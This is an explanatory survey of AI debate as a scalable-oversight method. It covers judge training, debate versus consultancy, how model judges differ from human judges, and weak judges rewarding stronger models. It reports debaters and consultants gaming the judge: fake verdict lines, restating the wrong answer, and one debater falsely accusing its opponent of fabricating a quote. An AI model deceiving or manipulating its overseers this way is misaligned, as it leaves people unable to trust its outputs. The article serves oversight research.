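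The model first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates, 564 of them by people and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo. It then debated against itself for practice. Whenever the side in training had to speak, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate split into a branch for each. Two rounds produced four complete debates, which the judge scored. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side over all the debates containing the speech. For example, an opening speech that led to debates scored at 0.8 and 0.6 received a reward of 0.7.

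The team used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs without a full reinforcement-learning loop. Let x be everything the debater has read so far, and let y₀ and y₁ be two speeches for the same side, with rewards r₀ and r₁. Then:

P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁)

Q = σ(β[log(π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

Loss = H(P, Q) − α log π(y_w|x)

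- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.
- P is the target, meaning how strongly the model should prefer y₀ to y₁. The constant γ, which was 7 for debate, sets how sharply a difference in reward affects the target.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference model.
- Q is the preference that the model currently shows, relative to the reference model. The constant β, which was 0.5, controls how far training pulls the two models apart. A larger β keeps them closer.
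- H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy, −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q), which is smallest when Q equals P.
- y_w is the speech with the higher reward. The last term, with α = 0.005, gently raises its probability.

In the paper, the last term is +απ(y_w|x). Minimising that would make the better speech less likely, which is the opposite of the stated purpose, so the formula above uses the standard form.

The target P is 0.89 for rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, but only 0.52 for rewards of 0.55 and 0.54, so the model learns little from the second pair, where the difference may be noise. Ordinary preference optimisation would treat both pairs as wins for the first speech. The calibrated judge's confidence lets training distinguish between them, and in an early comparison all three versions that used this confidence beat ordinary preference optimisation.

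These formulas don't use the correct answer. The method compares each speech only with another for the same side, so it encourages a debater with the wrong answer to argue well just as much as one with the right answer. The judge can get better at choosing between the two sides, but *Empirical Progress on Debate* concedes that this is still far from training models to be truthful themselves.

### What improved

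After training, the debater won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the version that had only imitated earlier speeches. When each version debated a copy of itself on 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained version than with the imitator. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to convince the same judge, and found no relationship between its skill at this and the judge's accuracy.

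They compared four formats, averaging over versions of the model from different stages of training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without sight of the other | 75% |
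| Debate | Both cases together, with a second round of replies | 77% |

Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Even the remaining two points may not be due to rebuttal, because judges were just as accurate on single-round debates, where debaters could not reply to each other.

The one-round experiments suggest another explanation, which is that facing an opponent during training changes what a model writes, even if it never has to answer that opponent. With a single round, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and only the debaters' training differs. In the second half of training, every debate-trained version still led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy-trained one, though the difference was not statistically significant for the last consultant.

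Debate's lead over double consultancy was also larger on hard questions. The team counted a question as hard if the imitator, when allowed to choose a side, picked the wrong one. Judge accuracy on hard questions was 65.7 per cent for debate and 62.0 per cent for double consultancy, compared with 82.5 and 82.2 per cent on easy ones. This is mildly encouraging, since people need help most with hard questions.

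### What the models learned to exploit

In pilot experiments, the team tried two crude tricks on the judge before it was fine-tuned. One was to begin and end a speech by restating the question with the wrong answer. The other was to end a speech with a line that copied the format of the judge's verdict and named the speaker as the winner. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by 10 points. Neither worked on the fine-tuned judge, so training on human verdicts removed some weaknesses that people would not share.

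The fully trained consultant used 70 per cent fewer quoted words than the imitator, and 98 per cent of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The judge still sided with it about half the time, up from 36 per cent. When Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same consultants, the two judges' results had a correlation of only 0.51. The consultant seems to have learned, in part, what appealed to one particular model.

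The results for the debaters were more encouraging. The debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, and their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. But in the opening speech of a sample transcript, before it had seen anything from its opponent, a trained debater quoted the story accurately and then added that "Debater B's quote is not found in the text". In its second speech, it accused its opponent of relying on an invented line, then quoted the same line itself. The software had marked the line as genuine both times, so a careful judge could spot the false accusation. The paper prints debates on only two questions, so it is unclear how common the tactic was or whether it won any verdicts.

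### People never judged the trained debaters

Arnesen and colleagues report no human verdicts on the trained debaters' transcripts. They trained the judge on debates by people and GPT-4-Turbo and did not update it on speeches by the Llama model. The same judge supplied the reward during the debaters' training and the verdicts from which they calculated judge accuracy.

The change of debaters affected the judge's verdicts in consultancy. At first the judge accepted the imitator's case only 36 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would have been right. The team suspects that the judge distrusted the imitator because it was less skilled than the consultants the judge had learned from, or just different from them. In a debate between two copies of one model, general distrust of the style should largely cancel out, because it applies to both sides. But the judge may still have misjudged the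 strength of particular arguments.

The 4-point gain is good evidence that the trained debates helped this judge choose correctly, even though the team used one judge for both purposes. The team counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the known answer, so the debater could not raise judge accuracy merely by pleasing the judge. A trick that works equally well for both sides wouldn't help the judge find the right answer either.

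The result is weaker evidence that the debates would help people, because the debaters may have learned to supply something that a language model can use and people cannot. For example, longer quotations could help a model judge recall the stories. Michael and colleagues warned that the public-domain stories they used had probably been in GPT-4's training data, so a model judge might draw on prior knowledge of them. Longer quotations would probably help a human reader too, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the model's recall and how much from help that a person would also get.

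The check with GPT-4o doesn't settle this, because both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. A high correlation also shows only that the judges' results rise and fall together. Suppose three versions of a debater win 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time with one judge, and 45, 50 and 55 per cent with another. The correlation is 1, but the debater's win rate rises only a quarter as much with the second judge.

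Collecting human verdicts could have answered the question at moderate cost. Detecting a rise in human accuracy from, say, 73 to 77 per cent takes about 3,700 verdicts by the usual statistical standards, which would cost around $17,000 at the rate Liu and colleagues paid. Measuring how often people agree with the judge on these transcripts, to within about 5 points, would take only a few hundred verdicts.

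### What followed

Later researchers have mostly moved away from training judges on human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2026), for instance, used an off-the-shelf judge in their maths experiment. They also dropped assigned answers and measured whether the model's own solutions improved, which the New York experiment did not do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that machine labels used in place of human ones can be brittle.

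*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tries a less expensive way to make model judges reflect human views. It prompts them with particular people's demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19, then compares them with human judges. However, a model prompted with a belief may not respond to a debate as a person who holds that belief would. When Carro and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs about a topic, its accuracy fell from 13 per cent before the debate to 8 per cent after it, while people in the same study became more accurate overall.

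The New York team's *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues instead that current models are not very good at debating or judging, and that debate probably needs many people in the loop and investment on the scale of today's RLHF.

### Choices for a builder

The accuracy of human verdicts can depend heavily on who is judging. When Michael and colleagues ran debates between people, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the whole group. The judges also saw the correct answer after every session, so they could learn from their mistakes. Paid strangers who judge one debate each get no such practice. Their verdicts may also carry biases that a builder can't easily filter out. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical devices swayed people overall, but could not establish an effect for any single device.

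Keeping only confident verdicts can make the training data more accurate, but also much smaller. In data from Carro and colleagues, accuracy after a debate was 61.3 per cent for all verdicts and 75.0 per cent for those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6 per cent of verdicts met that threshold, so getting the same number of usable verdicts would require collecting more than three times as many. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right 88 per cent of the time, only slightly more than average. A model trained only on confident verdicts would also see few close debates and might become overconfident about them.

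Choosing whose verdicts to train on is even harder when the questions are about values. *Empirical Progress on Debate* suggests that a single model of the human overseer makes sense where people can agree on standards, as they might for truthfulness, but not where they want different things.

Human judges learn how far to trust the debaters they see, and a model trained on their verdicts learns to trust debaters to the same degree. In the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, people arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13 per cent of the time, and judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. A model trained on verdicts about GPT-4 would be poorly prepared for a debater who deceives more skilfully. The training verdicts therefore need to cover debaters at least as skilled as those the model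 will judge, but such debaters may not exist until the debater models have been trained. People can take their place for now, but only while they argue better than the models.

Training a judge on known answers instead of human verdicts would keep people's mistakes out of the labels, and Anthropic researchers had already done this in 2023. The New York team tried both kinds of label in its pilot and got better calibration from human verdicts, probably because the known answers came without a measure of confidence.

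Mistaken labels also affect calibration. Suppose people pick the wrong side in one debate in ten, at random. If an answer is 80 per cent likely to be right, people will choose it 74 per cent of the time, and a model that predicts their verdicts will be slightly underconfident. But real mistakes cluster in debates where the wrong side argues well, so the model may be confidently wrong there. A builder could drop verdicts that contradict the known answer, but this would also drop many of the hardest debates. The known answers are imperfect too. From their debaters' ratings of the questions, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would match the official answer only about 92.5 per cent of the time.

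Recording only the winner gives little information about a close debate. If 70 per cent of people would side with A, asking ten of them who won gives an estimate with a typical error of about 14 percentage points. One person who reports 70 per cent confidence in A may come closer, and a builder can train the judge directly towards that figure. However, the judge then also copies people's overconfidence, which among Michael and colleagues' judges was worst above 90 per cent. The probabilities the judge assigns to the debaters' names avoid some of this, because they depend on which side people chose and not directly on how confident they said they were. Recording confidence along with the winner keeps both methods available, since confidence cannot be recovered later from the winner alone.

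## Checking whether a model judges debates as people do

A model that picks the right side as often as people do may still disagree with them in about a third of debates. Suppose a person and a model judge the same debates and are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 per cent of debates (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). Each debate has only two possible winners, so they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 68 per cent of debates, and disagree in the other 32 per cent.

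Part of this agreement is luck, since two judges who tossed coins would agree half the time. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge sides with each debater half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and an observed agreement of 0.68 gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

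Two judges' errors need not be independent. Judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time agree on every debate if they err on the same debates, and on only 60 per cent if they never err on the same one. In general, judges with accuracies a and b agree at least |a + b − 1| and at most 1 − |a − b| of the time. Two accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a model agrees with human judges, unless both are close to 100 per cent.

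### Separating the debates that people get wrong

Overall agreement can mislead too, because it rises when a model becomes more accurate, even if the model shares none of people's mistakes. This table compares four imaginary models with people who are right in 80 per cent of balanced debates:

| Model | Agreement where people are right | Agreement where people are wrong | Overall agreement | Kappa |
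|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 80% right, errors independent of people's | 80% | 20% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 80% right, half its errors shared with people | 87.5% | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Exact copy of people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The model that is always right and the one that shares half its errors with people have the same overall agreement and the same kappa, yet they would reward debaters differently. This difference shows up only when agreement is measured separately for debates that people judged correctly and debates they judged incorrectly. When people side with the truthful debater, a model that disagrees is rewarding a falsehood that people would have rejected. When people are wrong, disagreement counts against a model only if it is meant to predict their verdicts.

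A modified kappa can also separate shared errors from accuracy in a single number. It replaces chance agreement with the agreement that independent errors would produce, ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The always-right model and the model with independent errors both score 0, the model that shares half its errors scores 0.38, and the exact copy scores 1.

One human verdict per debate is a poor basis for the split. If nine people in ten would side with the truth, the tenth has probably made a mistake, and a model that disagrees with that person agrees with the other nine. With several verdicts per debate, a researcher can sort debates by what most people decide and estimate how much agreement is possible. Suppose 70 per cent of people favour the same side in every debate. Two people chosen at random then agree 58 per cent of the time, and a model that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random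 person 70 per cent of the time. No model could do better, so researchers should not expect 100 per cent agreement.

Human errors are also scarce. If people are right 80 per cent of the time, a sample of 400 debates contains only about 80 that they get wrong. The margin of error on agreement is about 5 percentage points for the whole sample but about 9 for those 80 debates. A study of shared errors should include extra debates that people find difficult.

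### Equal gains and different errors

In 2024, Khan and colleagues compared human and model judges, using GPT-4-Turbo and other models now long out of date. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. For each speech, the debaters wrote 16 versions and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. The team had selected its 21 human judges from 30 candidates, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. The final test used 47 questions.

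| What the judge had to go on | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over the question alone for both people and the model, so the model matched people on that measure. But debate beat consultancy by 10 points with people and by 22 with the model. A team that tested only the model would have thought debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large as it was for people. Accuracies of 88 and 76 per cent mean that people and the model could have agreed on anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent of individual debates, or about 70 per cent if their errors were independent.

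Model and human judges also made different kinds of mistakes. Model judges favoured longer arguments, even weaker ones, so the team imposed strict word limits. They sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, although they were instructed not to. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts on which people were underconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the team swapped the order of the answers, and in about a quarter of cases it did so while remaining more than 98 per cent confident. Human confidence was more useful. When the researchers kept only human verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and people were right on 94 per cent of those.

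When people picked the wrong side of a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A model judging from the same transcript reads the same weak arguments, so it may well make the same errors. People and models are less likely to share errors that come from a person's impatience or a model's bias toward length.

Khan and colleagues also tried training a model on human judging. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training on the correct answers made the judge more accurate, but training it to write out the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. But a less accurate model does not necessarily judge less like people. To test that, the team would have had to compare the model's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates.

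### The effect of a head start

Carro and colleagues tested much more recent models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers presented every debate in both orders, for a total of 200. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence both before and after reading the debate.

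People's scores rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but that result comes from only 92 of the study's 507 participants, who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, when not told what to believe, both started at about 85 per cent. GPT-5.2 then gained 5.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3.

These starting points make the changes hard to compare. People could have gained almost 59 points and the models only about 15. Guessing at random would have raised people's accuracy, which began below 50 per cent, but lowered the models' by about 35 points. After the debate, 53 of the 92 people were right. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 47 and 68 per cent, so their final verdicts were not clearly better than chance.

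A fairer comparison looks separately at verdicts that were wrong before the debate and verdicts that were right. Carro and colleagues report how many changed in each direction. The last two columns below apply each judge's rates of change to the human starting point and to Claude Sonnet 4's:

| Judge | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Result from a start of 41.3% | Result from a start of 85.3% |
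|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 57.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 47.5% | 78.9% |

At these rates, people who started with Claude Sonnet 4's initial accuracy would also have become less accurate, by about 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 would have gained about 6 points if it had started with theirs. Much of the contrast between them therefore comes from their different initial accuracy. The debates overturned right verdicts about equally often for both. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected a smaller share of its mistakes, but it had only 28 to correct, so the difference could be chance. GPT-5.2 did better than people in both columns.

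The rates might not carry over exactly. The few statements a model gets wrong at first are probably the hardest, so its mistakes would be harder to correct than people's. People who started at 85 per cent would also know more about the topics, so false arguments might mislead them less often. Even so, the table gives little evidence that people in general respond to debate better than models do.

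It also doesn't measure how often models agree with people, since the two may have changed their minds about different debates. The researchers have published their data, so the two could be compared directly. For their analysis of voting, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. Those groups could show how often people agree with each other, and so how much agreement to expect from a model.

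### Giving models human beliefs

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the head start by telling each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft do or do not exist. This lowered the average starting accuracy of five leading models to between 50 and 54 per cent. After the debate, GPT-4o reached 60.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1 per cent, both significant gains, while the accuracy of the other three barely changed.

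The averages hide large differences among judges who started with a false belief:

| Judges with a false general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

None of the models matched the human rise of 24 points, although this group had only 45 people and their gain was not statistically significant by itself. The instruction made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which corrected 43 per cent of its own mistakes but, when told to hold a false belief, mostly abandoned the right answers it still had. The prompt told models to answer authentically from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reason. A model may resolve that conflict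 by staying in character, which a person with a real belief doesn't need to do.

The prompted models were also more consistent than people. A person's general belief matched their first verdict on the specific statement 67 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the models. People apparently hold such beliefs loosely or don't work out what follows from them.

The same exaggeration appeared on panels of one person and two models, with one model told to hold the true belief and the other the false one. At every stage, the models with the true belief were 62 to 66 points more accurate than those with the false one. Among the people on these panels, the gap was 27 to 32 points. A simulated jury made up of such models would be far more divided by belief than a real jury.

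Discussion did little to improve the human panellists' accuracy. On the mixed panels, it went from 50.5 per cent before the debate to 54.3 after it and 57.1 after discussion, changes small enough to be due to chance. In groups made up only of people, it rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent with the debate and then fell slightly to 62.2 with discussion, although the participants became more confident. The accuracy of a majority vote of three people who had not talked to each other rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. The models on the mixed panels became less accurate after discussion. Those with the true belief were right 98.8 per cent of the time after the debate but only 88.4 per cent after discussion. Their stated confidence stayed high throughout, whereas people's rose at each stage.

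*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave model judges more detailed human characters and also used 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The human judges assessed 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o about claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. They were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate. Model judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time with human-like characters and 69.8 per cent without them.

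The study presents the higher accuracy as promising for supervision, and it may be, but the models with human characters are less impressive as imitations of people. Giving them those characters raised their accuracy to 8.4 points above that of the people they were supposed to resemble, while models with no character came within 0.3 points. That near match doesn't show that the plain models are good copies either, because judges with accuracies of 70.1 and 69.8 per cent could agree on anywhere from 40 per cent of debates to nearly all of them. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58 per cent. The models with human characters could agree with people on 49 to 92 per cent of debates, or 61 per cent if errors were independent.

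A stricter test would check whether the models change their minds in the same situations as people. Among people who were wrong before a debate, 62 per cent of those with low confidence changed to the right answer, compared with 33 per cent of those with high confidence. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 56.0 per cent among people with mainstream views but raised it from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent among sceptics. When a consultant argued against a right answer that the judge already held, sceptics kept that answer in 61 per cent of sessions and people with mainstream views in 40 per cent. A model that had taken on a sceptic's way of judging should show the same resistance.

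The two studies also got different results for the accuracy of models given human beliefs. The models with COVID-19 characters were more accurate than people, whereas most of the belief-prompted models that Carro and colleagues tested ended below the human figure of 57.6 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the prompts may differ in how strongly they override the models' existing knowledge. If so, the accuracy of such a judge depends partly on how far the prompt overrides that knowledge, which has little to do with how people with those beliefs read a debate.

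### Rhetoric that sways people and models

The hardest part of imitating human judges is reproducing their weaknesses. The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models do this, because people and six models judged the same debates. The team wrote four debates about detective stories, then made 64 altered versions in which one side used a rhetorical device. Human verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

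The team had planned to test whether people and models differ but dropped that comparison as less central. It did publish every model's verdict on every debate, so the same measure can be calculated for models. People chose the first speaker in 67 per cent of debates when that speaker used the device and in 50 per cent when the opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is half that difference. For models, the figures were 65 and 15 per cent. That is a shift of about 25 points, so on these debates the devices affected models about three times as much as people.

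Selection inflates the figure for the models. The team rewrote each altered debate until at least one model's verdict moved towards the side using the device and none moved away, so some debates would have passed by luck. If a device had no effect but each model's verdict changed at random 10 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction, the debate would still pass on about one attempt in five. The screening did not use the human verdicts, so they give a fairer estimate of the surviving devices' effect on people.

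The result shows that some rhetoric sways both models and people, but not how many weaknesses they share. People saw only the tactics that had swayed at least one model, so the test could not find tactics that fool only people. Those tactics are the most dangerous for someone who uses a model to predict what people will fall for. Giving people a random sample of the rejected debates would show how many such tactics the screen misses.

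The existing data could answer a smaller question, which is whether the altered debates that swayed more models also swayed more people. They should have if models and people respond to the same features. Some altered debates swayed only one model, while another turned five right verdicts out of six into none. Any pattern would be faint with fewer than five people per altered debate, but researchers could group the debates by how many models they swayed.

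### Who speaks first

People in the detective experiment were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The models showed the reverse pattern: they were right in 87 of 204 verdicts (43 per cent) when the truthful side spoke first and in 129 of 204 (63 per cent) when it spoke second. Overall, the models were right 53 per cent of the time and people 52 per cent, so comparing only the averages would have suggested a very close match.

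The results for each story show how far apart they were. The human figures here come from the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed:

| Story | Truthful side spoke | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 51% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 34% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 56% |
| School trophy | Second | 51% | 71% |

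If their verdicts were related only through the story, a randomly chosen person and a randomly chosen model would agree about 48 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. The true figure is probably higher, because the rhetorical devices shifted both their verdicts in the same direction.

Speaking order may not be the cause. There were only four stories, and each kept the same order in all its versions, so the people may have found the briefcase and trophy cases harder while the models found the other two harder. Either explanation counts against using these models in place of people, because the models would either have the opposite order bias or struggle with different cases.

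Carro and colleagues avoided this confusion by presenting every debate in both orders. With no instructions about beliefs, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. The figures for Gemma-3-4B were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Both models favoured the first speaker about twice as strongly as people did in the detective experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order when the team tested it with assigned beliefs. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest order bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about the same as people's.

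The format of the debate may explain some of these differences. In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote at the same time in each round. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had debaters take turns and found a bias towards the second speaker, who could reply to what the first had just said. The detective debates also used turns, and the models favoured the second speaker there too. A builder therefore needs to measure order bias for the particular model and format, since another set-up may show the opposite bias.

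Judging each debate in both orders and averaging the results cancels a model's order bias. This suits a judge that supplies reward, because a debater's place in the order has no bearing on whether it is right. But it also makes the model worse at predicting the judgments of any single person who has such a bias. People can't judge the same debate a second time without being influenced by the first reading, so researchers have to vary the order from one person to the next.

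The reasons judges give could help explain why people and models disagree. Among the people who explained their verdicts in the detective experiment, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time and the others 46 per cent. The difference was greatest in the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the 16 who didn't. The models also had to give a short reason with each verdict. Sorting those reasons the same way would show whether the models missed the physical clue in the necklace story, where they were right about a third of the time.

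## How accurate weaker model judges are

To imitate people overseeing more capable AI, most researchers have a stronger language model debate and a weaker one judge. They compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy after a consultancy and its accuracy alone. If the judge is no more accurate after a debate than alone, it has gained nothing from the debaters' greater ability.

Debaters can have an advantage over the judge by knowing more or by reasoning better. In the story experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al., the debaters knew more because they had read a text that the judge had not. But future systems will probably also reason better than people, and then a judge may have all the facts and still be unable to tell which debater is right.

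### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of advantage. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now long out of date, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced every question to a choice between two answers. On the three reading tasks, only the debaters saw the article. On the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

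| Task type | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone | Stronger model's own choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (3 tasks, article hidden from judge) | More accurate | More accurate for three judges, no gain for Gemma 7B | 88% |
| Maths, logic, science and general knowledge (5 tasks) | More accurate | More accurate for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, less accurate for the other two | 84% |
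| Questions with images (1 task, Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge) | More accurate | No clear difference | 71% |

Debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked information, and even then every judge did better by reading the article. Debaters seem to have helped mainly by passing on parts of the article. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiment, verified quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations with arguments.

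When nothing was hidden from the judges, the evidence that debate improved accuracy was weak. GPT-3.5's gain had a p-value of 0.037, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 times in 100. If the tests of the four judges were independent, chance would produce at least one such result about 14 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

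The last column of the table matters for open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would be right 88 per cent of the time on the reading tasks. On those tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate, where an opponent attacks the stronger model's choice. But when that choice was wrong, judges were far more accurate in open debate, and when it was right, they were slightly less accurate. Overall accuracy can therefore be higher for a judge that agrees too readily.

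The judge's accuracy stayed about the same when the team cut debates from three rounds to one, showed the judge six worked examples, or let debaters submit the best of four drafts. Choosing the best draft imitates training with less compute, so its failure to help is a mildly bad sign. Asking the judge to reason step by step either lowered accuracy or had no effect, perhaps because the weak judge's reasoning displaced the debaters' better reasoning. More capable debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mostly on the reading tasks.

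### Newer models and a judge that sees the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tests much newer models without hiding anything from the judge. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, the judge says whether the solution is correct. In the matching consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. As in open consultancy, no model has to defend an answer it would reject.

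The team used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests checked the programs, and grids had to match the answer exactly.

Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. To prevent this, the team used a measure called macro-F1. Suppose a proposer gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. An agreeable judge accepts all 100. A more selective judge accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Both judges give 70 correct verdicts. Macro-F1 scores each judge separately on recognising right answers and on recognising wrong answers, then averages the two scores. The formula for each is

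F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

When a judge is scored on identifying right answers, accepting a right answer is a hit, accepting a wrong one is a false alarm, and rejecting a right one is a miss. When it is scored on identifying wrong answers, rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, rejecting a right one is a false alarm, and accepting a wrong one is a miss.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 on right answers | F1 on wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
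|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 70% | 140/170 = 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Selective | 70% | 100/130 = 0.77 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 0.67 |

By this measure, debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain in plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 points |
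| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 points |

Macro-F1 rose by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairings. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the team simplified the judge's instructions. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

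The plain accuracy figures come from a later account by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The team published them after a reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often. The objection is fair, but the effect is too small to explain the results. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.5, and one that accepts 90 per cent at random has about 0.4. For the larger Qwen pairing, random judges that accepted as many answers as the real judge did in debate and in consultancy would differ by only about 1 point, while the real difference was 14.

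Elasky and colleagues also tested three of the pairings on more than 700 competition maths problems. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing (0.690 against 0.535) and for gpt-oss (0.746 against 0.682), bringing its total to five of eight comparisons. But only the larger Qwen judge did better after debate than with the answer alone, by about 5 points. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone, and the smaller Qwen judge scored 0.625 with the answer alone and 0.575 after debate. Consultancy made all three judges less accurate because it led them to accept wrong answers, so part of debate's apparent gain came from avoiding that harm.

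### Wrong answers accepted

In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, the share of all verdicts that wrongly accepted an answer was 7.3 to 10.0 points lower in debate than in consultancy. Most answers were right, so the change is larger as a share of the wrong ones:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted after consultancy | Wrong answers accepted after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 33% |
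| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 47% |

The share of verdicts that wrongly rejected an answer changed by less than 3 points. The team considers wrong acceptances more harmful in training because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. This may understate the harm of wrong rejections, since many training methods compare the rewards of several answers and make a right answer less likely if it scores below the others. These judges would still have rewarded between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers.

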